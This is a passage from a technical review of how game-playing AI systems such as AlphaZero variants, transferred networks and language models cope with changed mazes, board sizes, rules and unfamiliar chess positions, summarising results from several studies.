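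The search has trouble with new walls because walking into one has no penalty. If the network learned that a spot leads to the goal and a wall now blocks the way, simulations can run into that wall repeatedly. Each bump lowers the estimated value by only 5%, so it takes about 14 bumps in a row to halve it.

The modified search, which they call Extra-Deep Planning, differs from standard AlphaZero in three ways.

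- It sets C to 0, so it always follows the move with the best current estimate and looks further ahead along fewer routes.
- It keeps the relevant part of its search tree after each real step instead of starting again.
- It blocks loops by removing any move that leads back to a square already visited on the same simulated route.

The modified search did better than standard AlphaZero on every test maze and was close to optimal even with few simulations. The difference was greatest when both openings had switched sides, which makes the old route useless. In that case, standard AlphaZero hardly improved even with a fairly large number of simulations. A second comparison program, which used the value network but not the policy network, did better than standard AlphaZero in some mazes, though still far worse than the modified search.

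Tamassia and Böhmer then undid each modification in turn, in the mazes where both openings had switched sides:

| Change to the modified search | Effect |
|---|---|
| C raised from 0 to 1 | Much worse with few simulations, less so with many |
| New search tree at every step | Worse still with few simulations, but the loss also shrinks with more |
| Loops allowed | Score near zero with any number of simulations |

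Without loop blocking, the agent kept returning to where the opening used to be and never got past the wall, even with a search of 512 simulations.

A lower C helps in the mazes because this program tries every move from a position once before it applies the formula. The worked example above suggests that a higher C would bring the neglected move forward, but here every move gets a first try whatever the value of C. With four directions to choose from, this takes at most four simulations per position. On an empty Brick Tic-Tac-Toe board, it would take 48 for the first move alone, almost half of a 100-simulation search. The problem in the mazes is an inflated estimate, which a deep search exposes sooner. In a board game with a C of 0 and untried moves valued at 0, the search would not try the correct move for as long as the wrong one looked better than a draw.

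### How far the maze results apply to board games

The mazes have only one player, whereas in a two-player game the network also suggests the opponent's replies. If it rates the best reply too low, a greedy search will follow a line of play that a real opponent would refute. But a lost game returns −1, which lowers an inflated estimate much faster than the 5% lost by bumping into a wall.

The two networks also receive different inputs. The Brick Tic-Tac-Toe network receives the position of the block, but Tamassia and Böhmer's network receives only the agent's two coordinates, not the locations of the openings. Its output for a given position is therefore the same in every maze, and training on varied mazes could not have changed that. Their maze experiment isolates how search performs with an outdated network, but it can't show whether a network would generalise if its input included the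 change.

The most important modification, blocking loops, also has no effect in many board games. Tan and Motani point out that a position never recurs within a game of Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, because every move fills a square. The loops that ruined standard AlphaZero in the mazes therefore can't be what keeps the search from winning at E5. Chess allows repeated positions, but a player misled about an attack usually has many different ways to pursue it, and blocking repetitions would not rule them out. Keeping the search tree between moves would carry over easily, and some chess programs already do it.

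An earlier study, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), tested search with far more simulations. It trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. The agents used MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own simulator of the game, but the researchers also ran them with the true simulator, which is closer to how AlphaZero works. Search with the true simulator helped most when the agent had trained on few mazes. As the number of simulations increased, scores levelled off well below that of an agent trained directly on the test mazes, then began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

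Hamrick and colleagues attribute the fall to errors in the network, since the simulator was accurate. A larger search reaches more positions that the network has never learned to judge, and one badly overrated position can lead the search to a poor move. The effect was more extreme when they replaced MCTS with a search that examined all moves equally and relied on the value network. Performance then collapsed, even in the environments the agents had trained in. Ignoring the policy network helped in some of Tamassia and Böhmer's mazes, but it can also make performance much worse.

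### Whether minimax and plain MCTS generalise better

Tan and Motani conclude from their tournament that minimax and plain MCTS are "more generalizable" than AlphaZero. But neither method is trained, and both search from the new board under the rules they are given. They therefore have no training environment to overfit. They also have no generalisation gap in the usual sense, because there is no average training performance to compare with their average test performance.

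Grouping minimax and plain MCTS together as "search" hides a difference in how they generalise. Minimax copes with a moved block because people wrote an evaluation formula that works wherever the block is, but that formula would fail under other changes. If the goal became five in a row, it would still give its highest score to four, and a search two moves deep would rarely correct this. Plain MCTS would adapt without any rewriting because it plays its random games to the end and scores them by the new rules.

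The comparison is useful for choosing a program if the user cares only about how well the whole program plays. Someone who needs a program for boards with a block in an unknown place should choose minimax, which won all 490 games and took about a second per move. Giving the other programs the new rules isn't unfair to AlphaZero, because its own search receives them too. But minimax never learned anything, so its wins aren't evidence that one way of learning transfers better than another.

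The case for plain MCTS is weak even if we compare whole programs. With 10,000 passes per move, it won 51 of 100 games against minimax with the block in the centre. AlphaZero, trained only with the block in the centre, won nearly three-quarters of its games across all 49 block positions with 1,000 simulations, though it took about three times as long per move. Tan and Motani did not run MCTS on all the positions, so nobody knows which would have done better there.

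### Reporting scores with and without search

Researchers can separate the contributions of the network and the search by testing the same trained network with and without search, since a good score with search can hide a poor network. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes an AlphaZero agent that played optimally with search and considerably worse without it. In many positions, its policy network chose a winning move while its value network predicted a loss. Comparisons between programs also need to use scores that were all measured with search or all without it. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) presents QZero, which has a rating of about 2,000 to 2,100 without search, and rightly compares it with AlphaGo Zero's rating without search, not its much higher rating with search.

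A third score, from a search without a trained network, would show whether the old training still helps. Suppose that on a new board the network wins 20% of its games alone and 75% with search, while plain MCTS wins 50%. Adding search then raises the network's win rate by 55 percentage points, 25 of which take it above plain MCTS, so the old training still helps. If plain MCTS won 85% instead, the outdated network would be weakening the program.

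A comparison of AlphaZero with plain MCTS should give both programs equal time rather than equal numbers of simulations. On Tan and Motani's computer, an AlphaZero simulation took about 30 times as long as a plain MCTS simulation, so 1,000 AlphaZero simulations took as long as roughly 29,000 plain MCTS simulations.

Testing an agent at several search sizes is more informative than testing it at one. Under the standard rules of Go, KataGo's rating rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of simulations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports gains over the network alone of about 325 Elo points with 8 simulations per move and 1,762 with 512. If an agent's score on a changed board rises similarly, its search is correcting the network's errors and more time should help. If the score stays flat, as at E5, the researcher can check the prior of a known winning move and the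 value network's estimate of the position after it. A tiny prior would mean that the search never explored the move, while a low estimate would mean that the search explored the move and then abandoned it.

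## Changing board size, rules and goals

Brick Tic-Tac-Toe keeps the board size, rules and goal the same between training and test. Changing any of these can make generalisation harder than moving a block does. A trained network may not run on the new game, because its layers fit one board size and one list of moves. If it does run, its learned evaluations may still be correct, or they may be the opposite of correct for the new game.

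### A family of games with a known best move

Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, tested agents on a game whose difficulty they could adjust and whose perfect play is a short formula. An attacker has pieces on levels numbered from 0 to K and tries to get one of them to level K. Each turn has three steps:

1. The attacker divides the remaining pieces into two sets, A and B.
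2. The defender destroys one of the sets.
3. Every piece in the other set moves up one level.

The defender wins once no pieces are left. To play perfectly, the defender gives a piece at level l the value 2^−(K−l), which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chose sets at random. The sum of these values is the potential:

φ = Σ n_l × 2^−(K−l)

where n_l is the number of pieces at level l. The defender should always destroy the set with the higher potential. Suppose K is 4 and the attacker puts one piece from level 3 in set A and three pieces from level 1 in set B. A is worth 1/2 and B is worth 3/8. A defender that counted pieces would destroy B, and the piece in A would reach the top. Destroying A instead leaves three pieces that move up to level 2, with a total potential of 3/4.

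The rule works because the surviving set has at most half of the total potential, and moving up a level doubles that set's potential, so the total never rises. A piece at the top would be worth 1 by itself, so no piece can get there if the total starts below 1. If the total starts at 1 or more, the attacker can always split the pieces into two sets worth at least 1/2 each, and wins.

The same rule is best for every K and every starting potential, so the family meets Irpan and Song's condition that one policy should be optimal in all versions. A starting potential just below 1 leaves the defender little room for mistakes, and a larger K makes games longer, so the agent gets feedback less often. Raghu and colleagues trained defenders with three standard algorithms, and all three did noticeably worse at the harder settings. As in Nim, being able to represent a rule did not guarantee learning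 it. A single-layer network can represent the formula exactly, but deeper networks generally learned the game better.

### Defenders that met a new difficulty or a new attacker

Raghu and colleagues then changed the difficulty between training and test. At a starting potential of 0.99, defenders trained on harder games did better than those trained on easier ones. When the test game had fewer levels than the training game, performance fell as the difference grew, even though games with fewer levels are easier to learn from scratch. They did not test defenders on games with more levels than in training, because the network would have had no experience of the extra levels.

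The defenders also did significantly worse when the attacker changed, in games with 5 to 25 levels. They had trained against a perfect attacker, which splits the pieces as evenly as it can. The new attacker split them unevenly, with between 10% and 40% of the potential in the smaller set. In theory this attacker is easier to beat, because destroying the larger set cuts the total potential by at least a fifth.

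This may be because a perfect attacker often offers two sets that are each worth less than 1/2, and the defender can then still win whichever one it destroys. Those turns provide no evidence about which choice was better. The defender can therefore win in training without learning to compare sets accurately, much as an agent can win with the block at D4 without learning what a block does. Raghu and colleagues found that trained defenders sometimes destroyed an empty set and spared a set with a piece in it, and did this more often in games with more levels.

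Over eight training runs, defenders that trained against an attacker that was also learning coped noticeably better with the lopsided splits. Neither player had met an attacker that made such splits during those runs, so the improvement came from more varied opponents rather than practice on the test.

The researchers also used the formula to check every move. They trained a second network to imitate the perfect defender's choices, using positions from the first agent's games. This network made the correct choice more often than the first agent but won fewer games, because more of its mistakes turned a won position into a lost one. Counting correct moves can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order, so a test in a changed environment should count the mistakes that change the result.

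### Why many networks fit only one board

The defender's network takes 2(K + 1) numbers as input, one for each level of each set, so Raghu and colleagues had to adapt the input before they could change K. Board games have the same problem with board size. In a fully connected layer, every output has a separate weight for every input. If a network's final layer is fully connected, and takes one number for each square of a 7×7 board and outputs one number for each of the 49 moves, it has 49 × 49 = 2,401 weights. The same layer for a 9×9 board would need 81 × 81 = 6,561, and training on the smaller board provides no values for the additional 4,160 weights.

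A convolutional layer can handle boards of different sizes because it applies the same small filter everywhere. A 3×3 filter has nine weights for each input grid. It combines each square with its eight neighbours to produce an output for that square, so a larger board only requires applying the same weights more times. A fully convolutional network also produces its move probabilities this way, with one or more outputs per square. Its value estimate must be a single number, so the network first takes the average or maximum over all squares, a step called global pooling. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) used networks of this type in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. Their network for Gomoku (five in a row) has 180,472 parameters on both 9×9 and 19×19 boards.

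A graph network treats each square as a node and draws an edge between neighbouring squares. In the version that Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Train on Small, Play the Large*, put into AlphaZero, each layer updates the numbers h_k that describe node k by

h_k ← F((1 + ε) h_k + Σ h_j)

The sum runs over the node's neighbours j, ε is a constant and F is a small neural network whose parameters are the same at every node and do not depend on the number of nodes. Because the sum ignores the order of the neighbours, the network treats rotated and reflected boards alike. The researchers could therefore leave rotated copies out of the training data, which made training about five times faster.

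A network that can accept a larger board may still play badly on it. Its filters may have learned patterns that matter less there, or the game may require information from squares too far apart for the network to combine.

### Othello, Gomoku and Go on larger boards

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv trained their program for three days on Othello boards of sizes 5 to 8, and for two and a half days on Gomoku boards of sizes 5 to 9. They then tested it on boards up to 20×20 without further training. In Othello, a player places a piece to trap a line of the opponent's pieces between two of their own, and the trapped pieces change colour. The player with more pieces at the end wins.

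The opponents were ordinary AlphaZero programs that had trained directly on the large boards for about ten times as long. Each score covered 100 games, with a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5, and the researchers averaged the scores over five runs.

| What the program evaluated | Othello 16×16 | Othello 20×20 | Gomoku 17×17 | Gomoku 19×19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole board and sampled parts | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
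| Whole board only | 0.41 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sampled parts only | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The first row is the complete method, which applies the network to the whole board and to several smaller sections, then combines the results. The last row shows that local patterns contributed much less to skill in Othello than in Gomoku, where a line of five fits into a small area. A single Othello move can flip pieces right across the board.

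The perfect scores in Gomoku are less impressive because the AlphaZero opponent played poorly on the 19×19 board, as Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv acknowledge. Even the program that evaluated only parts of the board scored 0.98 against it. Limited computing power had led them to use a shallower network than the original AlphaZero. The score of 0.54 in 16×16 Othello is better evidence, since that opponent had trained for 30 days and had become fairly strong against a third player with a hand-written strategy.

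This third player chooses moves greedily by a hand-written score. It works on any board, so it provides a steadier standard. Against it, the complete method scored 0.85 in 16×16 Othello and 0.80 in 17×17 Gomoku. The same graph network scored only 0.32 and 0.34 after three days of training on the large boards. The calculation for separating difficulty from transfer would therefore give a negative loss from training on the wrong board. This is because the reference agent, trained on the large boards, had not finished learning. Games on a large board take longer and provide fewer examples per day. The experiment shows convincingly that learning is faster on small boards, but it can't show how far the transferred program falls short of a fully trained one.

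### Chess from 5×5 to 8×8

Chess needs a different design because a move involves two squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it reaches. AlphaZero's output has a separate channel for each direction and distance, so the number of channels also changes with board size, from 73 on the standard board to 49 on a 5×5 one. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (Rigaux and Kashima, 2024) represents each possible move as an edge between two squares and computes the move's probability from numbers attached to that edge. The network uses the same parameters for the 1,858 edges on the standard board and the 455 on the 5×5 board.

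Researchers trained one network only on 5×5 chess, then measured its Elo rating on the standard board against their own programs.

| Program | Training | Elo on 8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down AlphaZero | 500 rounds on 8×8 | 667 |
| Graph network | 100 rounds on 5×5 | 807 |
| The same graph network | A further 100 rounds on 8×8 | 1,876 |
| Smaller graph network | 500 rounds on 8×8 | 2,105 |

The transferred network outrated an AlphaZero program trained on the standard board, so it had learned something usable about chess in general. That program was far from its potential, however, because it had 5 layers instead of the original 40 and little tuning. The transferred network was about 1,300 points behind the graph network trained on 8×8 throughout, a gap at which the weaker player would score almost nothing. A couple of rounds of training on the new board raised its rating from 807 to 1,181,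 which suggests that much of the initial loss was easy to repair. By the end of its 100 extra rounds, it had caught up with the smaller network at a similar stage, for roughly the same total computing time.

In a published game on the larger board, the network trained on the 5×5 board seemed to undervalue its knight. Rigaux and Kashima suggest that this is because knights, which move the same way on both boards, have little room on a 5×5 board and are worth less there. Each rating comes from a single training run.

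### Matching inputs and moves between games in Ludii

A new game can also have different pieces and moves. Soemers and colleagues developed a way to transfer a network between games in Ludii, the collection of board games described earlier. Ludii represents every position as a stack of grids called channels. One channel might mark the first player's stones and another the square of the last move. The method copies the filter weights for channels that have the same meaning in both games.

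- Most input channels match directly, because Ludii encodes facts such as whose turn it is in the same way in every game.
- Piece types match by name, so a pawn in one chess variant corresponds to a pawn in another. If the names differ, the program compares the written rules for each piece and picks the closest.
- An input channel with no counterpart in the old game gets weights of zero, so the network ignores it until it receives further training.
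- Games in which players only place pieces have one channel for ordinary moves. Games in which pieces move have 49, for seven ranges of horizontal distance combined with seven of vertical distance.

The matching ignores the game's rules and goal. It treats a stone in Hex as equivalent to a stone in Go, although stones serve different purposes in the two games. Because nobody adjusts the learned judgements to suit the new game, the method is a fairly clean test of whether they transfer.

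Soemers and colleagues trained one network per game for 20 hours. Each transferred network then played 300 games against the network trained on the target game, with both sides using 800 search passes per move. A transferred network as good as its opponent would score about 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score without further training |
|---|---|---|
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% |
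| Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 19×19 | 100% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% |
| Gomoku, 15×15 | Gomoku, 19×19 | 66% |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | Gomoku, 19×19 | 18.7% |
| Breakthrough, square board | Breakthrough, hexagonal board | 0% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% |

The Breakthrough row is for an 8×8 square board and a hexagonal board of size 6.

### A success against a weak opponent

Minishogi is shogi on a 5×5 board with fewer types of piece. A network trained on it and transferred to full shogi beat the network trained on full shogi in 97% of games. Another result from the same set of experiments makes this weaker evidence of good transfer than it would be alone. Hasami Shogi is played on the full 9×9 board but has only one type of piece, so its network has a single set of weights for a player's pieces. The matching method copies these weights to all 14 types in shogi, which leaves the transferred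 network unable to distinguish a king from a pawn, yet it scored 52.7% against the network trained on shogi.

The shogi network had evidently learned little in its 20 hours of training, so the 97% shows that the Minishogi network was better than a poor opponent. The other results are broadly consistent with too little training on large boards. Games on these boards last longer and each position takes longer to process, so their networks completed fewer rounds of training in the same time. In Hex, the 13×13 network lost every game on its own board to the 11×11 network, which had never seen a board of that size. The Gomoku results are more mixed. The 9×9 network did worse as the board grew, scoring 44% on 13×13, 31.7% on 15×15 and 18.7% on 19×19, so skill learned on a very small board seems to have had limited use on larger ones.

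A score close to 50% can also be misleading. In Broken Line, where only diagonal lines count, a network that had learned to make lines of five scored 49.7% when the goal became six. The new goal may not have affected the score because most games were drawn. Some of the published scores are possible only if a draw counts as half a win, and after further training every match on that board scored between 49.8% and 50%.

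### A reversed goal

In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of the board with a chain of their own stones. In misère Hex, the player who completes such a chain loses. The board, pieces, legal moves and network inputs are the same in both games. The network trained on Hex lost all 300 games of misère Hex, and the network trained on misère Hex lost all 300 games of ordinary Hex.

The input didn't indicate which goal applied, as with the reversed goal in Nim, so the value network still rated a nearly complete chain as a win. The search used the new goal only where a simulated game reached its end. Transfer failed in both directions, so a weak opponent can't explain this result.

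The old training was still of some use, however. Soemers and colleagues trained the Hex network for another 20 hours on misère Hex, and it then scored 98.3% against the network trained only on misère Hex. The comparison favours the Hex network because it had twice as much training in total, but learning to make connections clearly did not stop it from learning to avoid them. A network first trained on 19×19 Hex scored only 3.3% on misère Hex after the same extra training.

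Transfer also failed in most cases when the rule for connecting stones changed. In Diagonal Hex, stones connect across diagonal gaps instead of along shared edges. Networks trained on Diagonal Hex scored 0% on ordinary Hex boards from 7×7 to 13×13. Some remained worse than a newly trained network even after 20 hours of further training, an effect called negative transfer.

### XLand, where the agent receives the goal

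Unlike the Hex networks, agents in XLand, DeepMind's collection of three-dimensional games, receive a description of their goal as input. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues define a task in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* as a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. A goal combines simple conditions such as "hold a purple sphere" or "see the opponent", and a player earns a point for each step in which its goal is satisfied. Players do not receive each other's goals.

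In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the final agents trained on roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The researchers held back other games and worlds for testing, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least one point in 94% of the test games. That is an easy standard to meet in a game of 900 steps, but the agents also did well at hide and seek and capture the flag without practice.

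Each generation of agents provided co-players, both opponents and partners, for training later generations. To score an agent on a goal, Stooke and colleagues averaged its results over many worlds for each combination of co-players and co-player goals, and took the lowest average. They divided this by the best result that a mixture of their own trained agents could guarantee. The score therefore adjusts for a goal's difficulty, but it measures agents against each other rather than against perfect play.

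The held-out games drew on the same set of conditions as the training games. In hide and seek, for example, one player must see the other, who must stay unseen. DeepMind's description of the training games includes a symmetrical version, in which each player has both aims. The test is closer to what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation than to a test on an entirely new kind of goal. Even so, it differs from misère Hex in the most important way, because the agents' input changed with the goal and training had rewarded them for using that part of the input.

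### Three altered versions of Othello

It is hard to tell from agents' scores which parts of a network two games can share. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) looked inside networks trained on two versions of Othello at once. These networks are small language models that receive a list of moves and predict which moves are legal next. The training games consist of random legal moves, so the task did not involve playing well. Chawla and colleagues altered Othello in three ways.

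- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost pieces of a trapped line change colour. If Black traps four white pieces in a row, the first and fourth turn black and the middle two stay white.
- In DelFlank, trapped pieces disappear from the board instead of changing colour. The starting position also differs, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own pieces.
- In Iago, the rules stay the same but every square gets a new label, so the same list of labels describes different moves.

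The researchers used linear probes to find how a network represents the board. These are simple formulas that predict the content of each square from the network's internal activity. Each probe corresponds to a direction in that activity. The similarity between the directions for two games is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Versions trained together | Similarity of the directions | Similarity after the best rotation |
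|---|---|---|
| Standard and NoMidFlip | About 0.95 in most layers | Slightly higher |
| Standard and DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Standard and Iago | About 0.03 | 0.98 |

The figures in the last column are well above chance, since random directions reach about 0.68 after the best rotation. For Iago, the two games share no label for the same square, yet the network built almost the same internal board for both, turned by a fixed rotation. The network also used the information the probes detected. When the researchers altered the internal board with a probe from one rule set, the network's predictions for the other changed nearly as accurately as with that game's own probe.

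The networks handled the rule itself separately. Many lists of moves are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a small group of components in the middle layers that responds to squares where the two boards differ and steers the prediction towards one rule set. Moves legal only in standard Othello initially received 48% of the probability given to moves legal in just one of the two games. Adjusting these components could reduce that share to 1%.

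With DelFlank, such ambiguous lists are extremely rare after the first few moves. On lists that were still legal in both games, the probe for the DelFlank board was right for only about 67% of squares, compared with 99% for the standard one, so the network fully represented a second board only where training made it useful.

The networks trained on both versions, so this isn't a changed-environment test, and all models used a single random seed. But it narrows down what could transfer. If a network already represents the board well, only a small part of it may need to change to follow a new rule, which fits the rapid recovery of the 5×5 chess network. To test this directly, researchers could train a network on two flipping rules and measure how many examples it needs to learn a third.

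### What the network's design settles before training

The choice of layers can rule out some forms of memorisation. The last layers of the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe network could learn a rule that applies only to D4, whereas a fully convolutional network has no weights specific to D4. It could still learn such a rule by locating D4 from its distance to the edges, but this would be harder. Training a fully convolutional network with the block at D4 and testing it with the block on the other 48 squares would show how much of the first network's failure came from its design.

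Sharing weights between squares does not help if information can't travel far enough. Each layer of the graph network passes information one square further, and Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv used only three such layers. They therefore added a node connected to every square, so that opposite sides of a large board could influence each other. Garrido Merchán found evidence of a related limit in networks whose parameters were written by hand, so training can't be the cause. On standard-size boards, in two games with different mechanics, a network without lookahead lost every game to a program that used the same kind of evaluation and searched two to four moves ahead. He attributes the losses to the architecture and suggests testing networks that can repeat layers as often as a position requires.

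The design of the output matters as well. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) tested agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with a different number of players than in training. The agents worked well with new partners, which the researchers credit to the network's architecture. A comparison agent that also used text did worse, particularly when it moved from a version with many possible actions to one with few. Language models can read and write about any board without new layers, so *GameSmith* (2026) tests them on variants with changed encodings, rules and sizes. However, a chess network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) followed the rules of unfamiliar variants but only partly adapted its strategy.

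## Unfamiliar positions and new games as tests for chess networks and language models

A changed-environment test depends on knowing what the agent encountered in training. Researchers chose and filtered the training positions for the chess network that followed the rules of unfamiliar variants, so they knew exactly what it had seen. Outsiders know very little about the training data of commercial language models, so they estimate how familiar a position is or use newly invented games.

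### A chess network with known training data

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on positions from ten million games on Lichess. The network has 270 million parameters and learned to imitate the chess engine Stockfish from examples that each pair a position with the move Stockfish rated highest. It reads the position as a line of text and gives a probability to every conceivable move. It uses no search, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

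The original collection held about 528 million positions. The researchers removed about 2.5 million in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and become another piece. The network therefore never trained on them, whereas the MetaOthello networks trained on both versions of their game.

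Mészáros and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Rule extrapolation means choosing legal moves in kinds of position absent from training. Strategy adaptation means choosing good moves when new starting conditions make the learned strategy less suitable. They measured move quality by checking whether Stockfish ranked the move first or among its ten best.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
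|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind: puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar kind: ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| New kind: puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| New kind: extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| New kind: bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| New kind: shuffled back row (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| New kind: 3–15 knights and 2–4 rooks against a king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

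The fairest comparison is between the two sets of puzzles, because each puzzle has a single good move. The network found the first move in 67.7% of the new puzzles and 70.5% of the familiar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, chance could explain the difference. Its illegal moves in the new puzzles all involved pinned pieces, which cannot legally move because they shield their own king, and it made this mistake in only 4 of 342 cases.

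The other rows are harder to interpret. Many opening moves are about equally good, so a good move often differs from Stockfish's first choice. The high top-ten figure for Chess960 is also weak evidence of skill. In these starting positions, neither Stockfish nor the network ever moved a pawn a single square, which leaves about 12 moves, and a random choice among 12 moves would be in the top ten 83% of the time. The 22.7% for the first choice is better evidence, since chance would give about 8%.

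The strange-looking knights-and-rooks positions are an easy test of legality. Black has only a king, so White is never in check and has no pinned pieces, and choosing a legal move requires little more than knowing how each piece moves. Matching Stockfish's exact move matters little, because a player with a dozen extra knights probably has many winning moves.

A network can also appear to have learned the rules because its test games resemble its training games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess move prediction networks against an attacker that played legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. Networks trained on large collections of good games seemed surprisingly resistant. The attacker succeeded significantly more often when each game began with 10, 20 or 30 random moves per player, and its success rate rose as the positions became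 less familiar.

### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also had their network play whole games against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, with 100 games against each. In standard chess, it finished third of the six players, about 105 Elo points above its opponents' average. In Chess960, it finished fifth, about 132 points below the same opponents' average. Unfamiliar opening moves can't fully explain this drop of roughly 240 points, because a full-strength Stockfish had already played ten moves for each side when the Chess960 games began.

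On Lichess, where the network played people and other programs, the loss almost disappeared. The network reached a rating of 1,550 in standard chess, above 48.5% of players, and 1,571 in Chess960, above 42.9%. The researchers suggest that people also lose strength in Chess960 because they too rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games.

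Horde is a larger change. White has 36 pawns and no king and tries to checkmate Black, who wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network's moves were legal 94.7% of the time when it played White and 97.2% when it played Black. But it finished last against five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish for chess variants.

The network won 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper's text gives 76 wins out of 250 as Black, but 76 is the total for both colours, and the table of results allows for only 45 as Black. Mészáros and colleagues take the better results as Black as a sign that the network can pursue a new goal, but this is weak evidence. Capturing pawns is usually good in ordinary chess too. With the new goal, Black also has the easier side, and won 61% of the games between different levels of Fairy-Stockfish. That advantage could explain why the network won 18% of its games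 as Black and 12% as White, even if it did not adapt to the goal.

### Why language models have no clear training environment

A language model learns by predicting text from an enormous collection, which companies rarely disclose. An experimenter therefore can't list the model's training contexts or calculate the first term in the formula for the generalisation gap. The collection probably includes game records, opening manuals, puzzles with their answers and the rules of thousands of games, so a position that looks new may have appeared on a website alongside the best move.

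Matches between models avoid fixed questions with published answers, but the positions can still resemble those in the training data. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from five companies play chess, with 40 games for each pair. They argue that the depth of the games rules out rote memorisation. In one version, each game begins from one of the 20 most popular two-move openings on Lichess, to test how well models adapt. Popular openings are the most likely to appear in training text, so this is still close to a same-environment benchmark. According to Stockfish, the models were roughly level early in the game, and the gaps between them grew in the middle. That would happen if they all knew the openings, but also if small mistakes built up over time.

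### Common, random-play and randomly assembled positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) estimated how familiar each position was, because the models' training data was unknown. They tested the models on 500 positions of each of three kinds.

- Common positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. They are all well-known openings.
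- Random-play positions arise when each side makes ten random legal moves from the normal start. None is in the database, but most pieces are still near their usual squares.
- Randomly assembled positions have two kings and up to ten other pieces per side, all on random squares. None of these is in the database either.

Each model received one position at a time as a line of text and had to return its best move without using tools. The researchers used Stockfish to measure how much each move lost in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000 centipawns, which was also the penalty for an illegal move.

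They collected the GPT answers in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026. The table gives the share of illegal moves.

| Model and release date | Reasoning setting | Common | Random-play | Randomly assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | Not available | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Not available | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
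| GPT-5, August 2025 | Moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | Minimal | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT figures are for moves written as pairs of squares, such as e2e4, and the other two rows are for standard chess notation, such as e4. The GPT models show the same pattern in both notations. Claude's last figure includes 200 answers that reached the length limit, mostly without giving a legal move, and falls to 54.3% without them.

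The legal moves also got worse as the positions became less familiar. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost an average of 26 centipawns in common positions, 292 in random-play positions and 537 in randomly assembled ones. In the assembled positions, the legal moves of the GPT models with little or no reasoning were no better than random legal moves.

Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, with two seconds per move. It made no illegal moves because, like AlphaZero, it can only choose legal ones. The random player also chose only legal moves, which is partly why it beat most of the GPT models when illegal moves counted as losses of 1,000. Pleiss and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison for future work, in which the language models also choose from a list of legal moves.

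### Novelty, difficulty and check

Pleiss and colleagues point out that the three kinds of position differ in number of pieces, pawn structure and the need for exact calculation, as well as in familiarity. The moves could therefore be worse partly because the positions are harder. They have no results from people on the same positions to settle this. Leela's average loss also ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns, presumably lowest on the common positions and highest on the assembled ones. Leela's results don't settle the question either, because its self-play would rarely have produced the assembled positions, so they were probably unfamiliar to it too.

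The researchers consider the illegal moves stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and checking a move against them requires no strategic judgement. An agent that knows the rules should need more time on a strange board but should not break them more often. However, the researchers give too little weight to a difference they report in an appendix. The player to move was in check in 54% of the assembled positions, compared with 3.4% of the random-play positions and 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check may only make a move that ends the check, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal.

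Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of illegal moves on the assembled boards occurred in positions with a check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of positions with a check and only 0.9% of those without one. At that setting, nearly all the remaining illegal moves are failures to detect a check or respond to it legally.

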